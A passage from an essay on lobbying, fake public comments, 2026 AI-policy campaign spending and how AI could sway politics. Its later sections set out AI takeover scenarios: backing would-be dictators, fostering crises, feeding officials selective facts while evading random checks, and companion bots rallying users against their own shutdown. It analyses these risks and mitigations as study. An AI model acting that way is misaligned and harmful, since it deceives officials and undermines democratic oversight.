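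Baumgartner and colleagues identified 2,221 main advocates in their study, about 40% of whom were government officials. Most officials involved in an issue had already chosen a side and were lobbying their colleagues. The few neutral officials were usually technical staff, such as those who estimate what a bill will cost. An AI with a sound technical argument might do best with these staff, since they have no declared position to defend and their estimates can greatly affect a debate.

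Clever arguments sometimes move legislators. Baumgartner and colleagues retell a case from the political scientist William Riker, in which Senator Warren Magnuson wanted to stop the Pentagon from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States. Magnuson didn't have the votes when the debate was about the danger of the gas, because most senators were relieved that it wasn't coming to their own states. He then argued that President Nixon had ignored the Senate's right to be consulted, and he won because enough senators cared about the Senate's standing.

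Magnuson connected his proposal to something the senators already cared about, so he didn't need to change what they wanted. An AI could search for such connections much faster than he could. But Riker picked his cases because the tactic worked in them. Baumgartner and colleagues agree that politicians constantly try to reframe issues, but warn that success is "a different matter". Opponents can reframe too, and events often matter more than either side's wording. The House of Representatives endorsed a giant particle accelerator in 1991 and voted against it a year later, after the budget deficit had become a bigger national concern.

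### Helping allies instead of changing minds

Lobbyists spend a great deal of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying were mainly persuasion, they should spend most of it with undecided legislators. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains the time spent with allies by treating lobbying as a matching grant, in which lobbyists give information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who use them to pursue a shared aim.

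Suppose a legislator cares about both river pollution and school meals, and her staff have 100 hours to divide between them. An environmental group offers an hour of research for every hour her staff spend on rivers. An hour on rivers now achieves twice as much, so she will probably have her staff spend more time on them, even though her opinions haven't changed. The same offer would be useless to a legislator who opposed cleaning up the rivers, because she wouldn't want her staff to spend any time on it.

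This theory leaves some room for lobbying that changes minds, but Hall and Deardorff expect the right conditions for it to be fairly uncommon. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, 69% of sides worked with legislative allies, which is consistent with the theory. The figure was 77% among sides seeking change and 57% among those defending the status quo. This suggests that lobbyists think helping allies is worthwhile, though it doesn't prove that the help had any effect.

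A limit on persuasion would not limit this kind of help, since the legislator already agrees with the lobbyist. But the lobbyist would still need allies, and unlimited free research would not give an ally a second vote or remove a colleague's veto.

### Getting a hearing

Before anyone can persuade an official, the official has to listen, and some people get a hearing more easily than others. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment that tested whether political donations help. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who had donated to campaigns, but told only a random selection of the offices that these members were donors.

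When congressional offices thought they would be meeting ordinary constituents, only 2.4% made the member or the chief of staff available, according to the Election Law Blog. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. These donors weren't famous or especially rich. Kalla and Broockman suggest in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network that big donors could get a hearing far more easily.

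Donors may not have this advantage everywhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to local governments in five American states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. The results may differ because the law requires local governments to answer such requests, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet. Neither experiment measured whether access changed a decision.

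An AI can also write to legislators directly. In 2020, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators, according to their Brookings article. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model from that year, wrote the rest. The emails covered guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

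Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones. With more than 16,000 emails of each kind, the gap is probably real, but it matters little in practice. Someone using GPT-3 would have needed to send only about 12% more emails to get the same number of replies, and AI can write extra emails at almost no cost. Models have improved a lot since GPT-3, so the gap in quality has probably closed.

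But a reply doesn't show that a legislator will vote differently. Legislators' offices often thank people for writing whether or not they agree, and the experiment measured only whether an email seemed worth answering. If legislators come to suspect that a machine wrote most of their mail, they may also give less weight to all of it, including letters from real constituents, so AI could make letters a less effective way to persuade them.

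### Public comments on proposed rules

Regulators have a formal duty to listen. In the United States, a federal agency usually has to publish a draft of a new rule, invite comments from anyone, and respond to the significant points when it issues the final version. If it ignores a serious objection, a court can strike the rule down.

The agency has to answer the reasons people give, and it can answer an objection once even if a thousand letters repeat it. A single comment that reveals a mistake in the agency's cost estimate may therefore matter more than a million that say "I oppose this rule". A capable AI could be very good at finding such mistakes, but the agency's experts can check what it finds, so its influence depends partly on whether the mistakes are real. An objection can also help the rule's opponents without persuading the agency, because they can take it to a judge if officials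 answer it badly.

Courts can also undo successful persuasion. In 2024 supporters of net neutrality persuaded the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to restore net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. A federal appeals court struck the rules down in January 2025 because it read the law differently than the FCC did.

An earlier fight over the same rules shows how little the number of comments can mean. The FCC received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, and an investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021). A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, which supported repeal. The investigation found no evidence that the companies directly knew of the fraud, according to The Philadelphia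 Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). Another 9.3 million fake comments opposed repeal, and one college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The side with more fake comments lost. The commission voted three to two, along party lines, to repeal the rules. This suggests that the 2016 election mattered more than the comments, because it changed who sat on the commission. None of this required modern AI, but AI can word every letter differently, which makes a coordinated campaign harder to spot.

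### The Southern California air rules

A more recent case may show that a large volume of comments can sway regulators. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, considered two rules to discourage gas-fired furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have paid fees starting at $100 for each furnace and $50 for each water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board voted 7–5 against them after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them, according to Canary Media. It normally receives only a few comments on a proposal.

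The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) revealed that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises its platform as AI-powered. The title's claim that the comments were AI-generated goes further than the evidence. After the article appeared, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although other clients were using it to write theirs. He declined to explain how the company had produced the letters. Clevinger has an interest in denying that AI wrote them, but nobody has published evidence that he is wrong.

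It is also unclear how many of the emails were fake. The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and only five replied: two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to estimate the share of unauthorised emails. Clevinger suggested that people had forgotten. He also said the campaign had contacted over half a million people. If so, 20,000 genuine messages would have required a response rate of about 4%, which is higher than the campaign chatbots got but not absurd.

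The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes similar cases elsewhere. Ten San Francisco Bay Area residents said they had not sent the emails about clean air rules that carried their names. Some people in North Carolina said the same about emails supporting a gas pipeline. If these accounts are accurate, the main deception was about who sent the emails, and AI-written text may have been a minor part of it.

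It is harder to tell whether the emails changed the board's decision. People inside the agency thought the emails almost certainly had an influence, and the vote was 7–5, so two members changing sides would have reversed the result. But Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted against the rules, said she did so because of the cost to households. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the email campaign, said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the gas company SoCalGas was part of a wider campaign. It also describes the vote as a decision to consider more alternatives, so the board may not have rejected the idea permanently.

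The board includes elected politicians, so the number of messages may matter more there than it did at the FCC. A politician who gets 20,000 angry emails learns something about the next election if the emails are real. Fake emails mislead the politician about voters without persuading him or her that the rules are bad. A simple check, such as asking a few hundred senders to confirm their messages before the vote, would have made the emails much more informative.

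### The 2026 contest over AI rules

Political groups spent heavily in 2026 to influence AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light national rules to replace varied state laws. Its opponent, Public First, wanted stricter oversight and received much of its money from the AI company Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results after the November elections.

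| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Primary race of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These committees were mostly trying to choose officials rather than persuade them, and they weren't trying very hard to persuade voters about AI either. Leading the Future's planned adverts were about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity and might not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Cryptocurrency companies had used the same approach in 2024. It avoids having to argue for a position that most voters may be unwilling to accept.

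The committees' success rates are weak evidence of their influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Both networks also concentrated on party primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections.

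Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. He lost his primary in June although his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. This result is consistent with contest functions, in which spending more only improves the chance of winning, and we can't tell from one race what effect the money had. The victory also had downsides. Many OpenAI employees objected, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation, and another major donor left the group.

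Elsewhere, money achieved less than donors might have hoped. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a committee closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the final weeks supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost, although Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts supporting Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect and then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Helping politicians win doesn't guarantee that they will support their donors' policies, especially when their voters disagree with their donors. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

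Veto points may still let Leading the Future get much of what it wants, even if it loses the public argument and many of its chosen races. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome determined opposition, so 41 senators can stop a strict national law on AI. Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, pointed out after the election that no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes.

But the same rule works against the group's other aim. New York, California and Colorado have passed their own AI laws, which are now the existing policy in those states. To override them with a single national standard, the industry needs Congress to pass a bill, and its opponents need only 41 senators to block it.

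## Could an AI get its way in politics without exceptional persuasion?

Political donors often try to influence who holds office rather than change officials' minds, and lobbyists spend much of their time helping legislators who already agree with them. An AI could do both, and it could also benefit from a small advantage over human persuaders, from officials' trust in a good adviser, or from controlling what people read and vote on. A ceiling on persuasion would limit some of these more than others, and some hardly at all.

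### What a small advantage is worth

Suppose an AI raises its side's chance of winning a political contest from 50% to 55%. How much this helps depends on how many contests the side has to win and whether it can lose some and still get its way. The figures below assume the contests are independent.

| What the AI's side needs | At 50% | At 55% |
|---|---|---|
| As many wins as possible in 40 contests | 20 expected | 22 expected |
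| A majority of 41 seats | 50% chance | 74% chance |
| Five particular wins in a row | 3% chance | 5% chance |
| Five wins in a row, with 20 separate attempts | 47% chance | 64% chance |

Two extra wins in 40 would be almost impossible to notice, because luck alone often changes the total by three or more. Even someone who knew that the chance of winning without the AI was exactly 50% would need results from nearly 800 contests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI that wanted many laws to favour it slightly more could therefore gain a lot without anyone being able to prove it.

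A small advantage helps most when wins in some places can make up for losses in others, as in a race for a majority of seats. In real elections, though, seats often swing together. If one national mood decided all 41 seats, the chance of a majority would rise only to 55%.

A plan that needs every step to succeed would still fail 19 times out of 20. Repeated attempts help if a failure does little to hinder the next attempt, but a failed attempt to gain power may alert people. If each failure had a 50% chance of ending the effort, the AI's chance of ever succeeding would be under 10%, however long it kept trying.

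### Backing many politicians and waiting

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is an essay about how little persuasive skill an AI would need to take over a country. In it, the author argues with a friend who thought there was mostly "an efficient market for power". Ambitious people are always looking for ways to gain power, so few easy ones remain, just as bargains disappear from an efficient market because somebody has already taken them. The friend added that when someone finds a new way to gain power, people adapt and resist, whereas software can be hacked in a moment.

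The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had each gained control of a country, so an AI should be able to help someone else do it. It could back many ambitious people and give the most help to those who made progress. It could then wait for a crisis, or help cause one. The author expects AI to create suitable conditions anyway, for example through mass unemployment.

The AI could also concentrate on a few key people, starting with the heads of AI companies. They already expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, tend to favour what they helped to create. Nearly a billion people use their companies' chatbots, and the companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere.

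One objection to the historical examples is that even dictators had to work with other powerful people. The author answers that Stalin still got the atomic bomb built, and that that much control would be enough for an AI that needed factories and weapons. AI surveillance would also make it easier for a future dictator to check that subordinates obeyed.

Another objection is that dictators were lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity. But an AI could wait for years too. The author adds that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans long before carrying them out, and that such open ambition is far more common among dictators than other people, which suggests their success wasn't pure luck.

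This shows that ambition helps, but not that it works reliably. Suppose 1,000 people in a country want absolute power and one of them gets it. Ambition may have been essential, but each had only a 0.1% chance. If an AI's help made someone twenty times as likely to succeed, their chance would still be only 2%.

Backing 50 such people in different countries would give the AI about a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. But if each also had a 2% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one was caught would also be about 64%. One exposed politician might lead investigators to the rest, so backing many people could be more dangerous for the AI than backing a few.

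The essay's examples also require more than slight superiority. Lenin and Hitler were among the most effective political leaders in history, whereas experiments have shown only that AI beats champion debaters by a few points in a short text conversation. One commenter on the essay suggests a more modest version, in which several talented people grow fond of a likeable AI that isn't especially clever. They might not trust each other, but they would all trust the AI, so it could coordinate them. The commenter also notes that the most useful people, such as engineers and security experts, seem less likely than others to become attached to chatbots.

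There is some evidence that institutions adapt, as the friend predicted. British councils and parliamentary offices have received a surge of letters apparently written with AI, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian. One MP's office stopped answering automated campaigns, and ombudsmen have started to limit the length of complaints. But a surge in letters is easy to notice, and people would have much less to react to if a politician won an ordinary election with secret help from an AI.

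Competition might also limit what any one AI could gain. Another commenter expects that if everyone had persuasive AI, more people would compete for power, which would end up more evenly spread. That depends on everyone getting comparable AI and on the AIs not sharing a hidden aim.

### An adviser that is usually right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from January 2026, argues that people should picture a persuasive AI as an adviser whom they nearly always benefit from believing, rather than as the salesman they imagine now. The essay concerns AIs that outperform humans at every job that can be done remotely, and it assumes that they are trying to convince officials of specific false things.

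In the essay's main example, an AI tells a politician that a long-serving adviser is secretly undermining him. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. This time, other evidence seems to support the AI. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank report has criticised the adviser's record, and constituents are sending emails to demand something the adviser opposed. But AI produced the report and amplified the emails, some of which were fake. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives him the weakest arguments available.

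An AI can influence a politician without making him believe anything absurd, and perhaps without lying, by choosing which true facts to show him. On this view, officials who distrust their AIs will also work more slowly and lose out to those who don't.

Checking the AI's work at random would offer little protection. If the AI gives 1,000 answers and lies in one, an official who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the lie. Checking the 20 most important answers would work much better, because an AI has little reason to risk its reputation over something trivial. But the official would have to know which answers were important and be able to check them without the AI.

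A commenter on the essay replied that politicians already rely on technical advisers whose aims differ from theirs. These advisers may exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events become too confusing for leaders to follow, even with help from rival advisers, and the obvious response would be disastrous. Leaders would then have to defer to their AI advisers, which the commenter would call a temptation to rely on competence rather than a problem of persuasion.

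The author answered that human advisers rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that leaders have still done most of the thinking about whom to believe. An AI could advise a whole government and also summarise the documents and conversations that leaders might use to check its advice. The commenter then agreed that leaders would probably be strongly tempted to defer to such capable AIs. So they disagreed partly about how capable the AIs would be, and partly about whether "persuasion" is the right word. The word matters because a limit on persuasion would do little to stop leaders from deferring to AIs.

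Rival advisers can check an AI only if they can see what it told the official, understand the subject and have a motive to expose any lies. A second copy of the same AI may have no such motive. The essay therefore recommends using AIs with conflicting goals, placing them where they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would help copies in different parts of government coordinate.

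Even then, an official who hears two AIs disagree might dismiss the disagreement as a routine mistake or trust the AI he prefers. The debate experiments described earlier suggest that an opponent would help, though many judges still chose the wrong answer.

### How officials use AI advice now

Politicians use AI. Researchers in Sweden and Scotland looked for signs of AI writing in 13,565 Swedish parliamentary motions and 4,209 British parliamentary statements, according to Mediafax's *Politicienii folosesc inteligența artificială pentru discursuri și legi fără să spună alegătorilor*. About 15% of the British statements from 2026 had at least one paragraph that the researchers' software classified as AI-generated, up from 3.5% in 2022. In Sweden the share rose from 1.7% of motions in 2022–23 to 9.4% in 2025–26. None of these texts mentioned AI. The software can't show whether an AI only polished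 a paragraph or suggested the policy, which would give it much more influence.

Some leaders also use AI to think about policy. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he regularly asked chatbots for a "second opinion". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. But Marsh (2026) reports in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* that when the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Rival advisers can't check a chatbot's advice if the government doesn't acknowledge receiving it.

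The clearest case of officials adopting an AI's judgements comes from the United States. In 2025 two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They asked whether each one related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. One of the grants it flagged was for a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. DOGE used ChatGPT's answers to justify ending more than 1,400 grants, according to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026).

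A federal court ruled in May 2026 that the cuts were unconstitutional. The government had tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, but the court treated them as the government's own. So officials deferred to an AI on a large scale, and an outside institution corrected them about a year later. However, DOGE's staff already aimed to cut these programmes when they arrived and used ChatGPT to do it, so ChatGPT didn't persuade them to make the cuts.

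The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, persists with new AI tools but seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An older paper, *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, reports that participants in an experiment overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. An AI may therefore find it easiest to push officials in a direction they already favour.

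Current chatbots also tend to agree with the people they advise. AlgorithmWatch asked one to answer emails from the offices of two German politicians, one sympathetic to strong AI regulation and the other worried about it. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told the first that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured caution, with "medium" confidence each time. Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed opposite opinions, so either could have caused it. He adds that similar changes often had no such effect.

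An AI could shift people's decisions while appearing to agree with them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make choices with advice from an AI on subjects such as investments, redistribution and public policy. The AI flattered them and gave more reasons for their initial leanings than against them, but its advice moved people away from those leanings on average, contrary to what most experts had predicted. However, these participants weren't officials, and the AI wasn't pursuing a goal of its own.

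Some governments restrict AI advice. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or journalists. Such rules are hard to evaluate because so much AI use goes unrecorded. Overall, there is good evidence that officials use AI and some evidence that they defer to it, but almost none that an AI has changed what a government wanted.

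### Gradual influence through everyday tools

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that predates ChatGPT, accepts that a stranger can rarely change someone's important views in a short conversation. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, and an AI could be a close friend to millions of people, which no person can.

The essay describes two products that might let an AI get its way in politics without exceptional persuasion. One is a companion that forms an emotional bond with its user over several months and influences them about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The other is an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters its users can check, so they come to trust it on matters they can't. They let it summarise the news, and eventually find it hard to switch to another product.

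The author gave each product a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AIs could plan strategically over long periods. The estimate was 15% for a more persuasive AI, which about half of people would trust over other sources even after being warned that it might lie. The author described these as "very made-up numbers".

Everyday contact could also overcome the fading found in experiments, because an AI only has to bring its users back before the effect wears off. If 40% of an effect remains after a month, about 3% fades each day. Suppose an assistant nudges its user's opinion by a tenth of a point every day, which would be too little to detect in most experiments. The shift would level off at 0.1/0.03, or about 3.3 points. If half of all voters used the assistant, the average shift across the electorate would be about 1.7 points, compared with 0.2 for the text-message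 campaign described earlier. (This assumes that the nudges keep working, which nobody has tested.)

A company could use this kind of relationship to fight regulation. In the essay's pessimistic scenario, companion bots tell users that they are afraid of a proposed law because it would cause the bots to be modified or shut down. Users might then oppose the law out of sympathy, without hearing a good argument against it.

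AI can also help human persuaders without talking to the audience directly. Tools for this include programs that predict which messages will work, feeds that select what people read, and coaching programs that suggest what to say during a conversation. Small improvements could compound. Suppose each member of a movement recruits one replacement before leaving, so its size stays constant. If a tool raises recruitment by 10%, the movement will be almost seven times as large after 20 rounds of replacement.

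That growth would slow as the movement ran out of people to recruit, and rival movements could use the same tools. Large movements would still have an advantage because they have more data about what works. One prediction is that persuasion tools and defences against them will both improve gradually, so public debate will get somewhat worse but not collapse. Even a modest decline could make it harder for a society to recognise that an AI was misaligned.

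Everyday tools may not give an AI this much influence, because people may use competing assistants and someone may notice a consistent slant. *Risks from AI persuasion* also points out that a company can easily ask users what they think right after a conversation, but finds it harder to learn whether their behaviour has changed permanently. Its author thinks that many past fears about new media and public opinion were exaggerated, and puts the risk from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of the risk from more standard failures to control AI.

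### Money, services and the order of business

An AI with money could buy political influence that it couldn't win by argument. It might earn the money through human partners or steal it, then fund candidates, hire lobbyists or bribe officials. But payments leave records, the AI would be competing with people who are already rich, and large sums have often bought donors less influence than they hoped.

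Useful services can create dependence without any payment. If a ministry can no longer write its budget without an AI, whoever controls that AI gains bargaining power because they could take it away. The best protection is being able to switch. Britain's government switched away from Redbox, its own AI assistant, which had over 6,000 users in summer 2025. By October the government was closing it down, partly because many departments had free access to Microsoft's Copilot. Since officials replaced one AI with another, they avoided dependence on a particular product but not on AI.

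An AI that summarises documents can influence a decision by leaving things out. Britain's Home Office uses AI tools in every asylum decision, including a tool that summarises the applicant's case, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group, which campaigns for digital rights, found that the department's subject experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. An official who relies on the summary instead of reading the full file probably can't spot an omission.

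AI can also weaken existing control over information. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, notes that chatbots challenge how civil servants manage what ministers see. A minister can now get another view in seconds and question officials more effectively, but may also become attached to a superficial point. If the minister's chatbot and the department's summaries come from different suppliers, the minister can use each to check the other.

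Control of an agenda can decide a vote even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a council has three equal factions and one empty plot of land:

- The first prefers a park, then housing, then a car park.
- The second prefers housing, then a car park, then a park.
- The third prefers a car park, then a park, then housing.

Suppose a council with three equal factions is choosing between a park, housing and a car park. Two factions prefer the park to housing, two prefer housing to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the park. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the outcome. Starting with the park against housing leads to a car park, starting with housing against the car park leads to a park, and starting with the car park against the park leads to housing. An AI that drafted the agenda could get whichever result it wanted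 with no persuasive ability.

Setting the order of votes works only when preferences form a circle. If one option would beat each of the others in a direct vote, it wins in any order, provided councillors vote for what they prefer. Councillors who see how the agenda affects the result can also vote tactically, change the order or have someone else draft the agenda.
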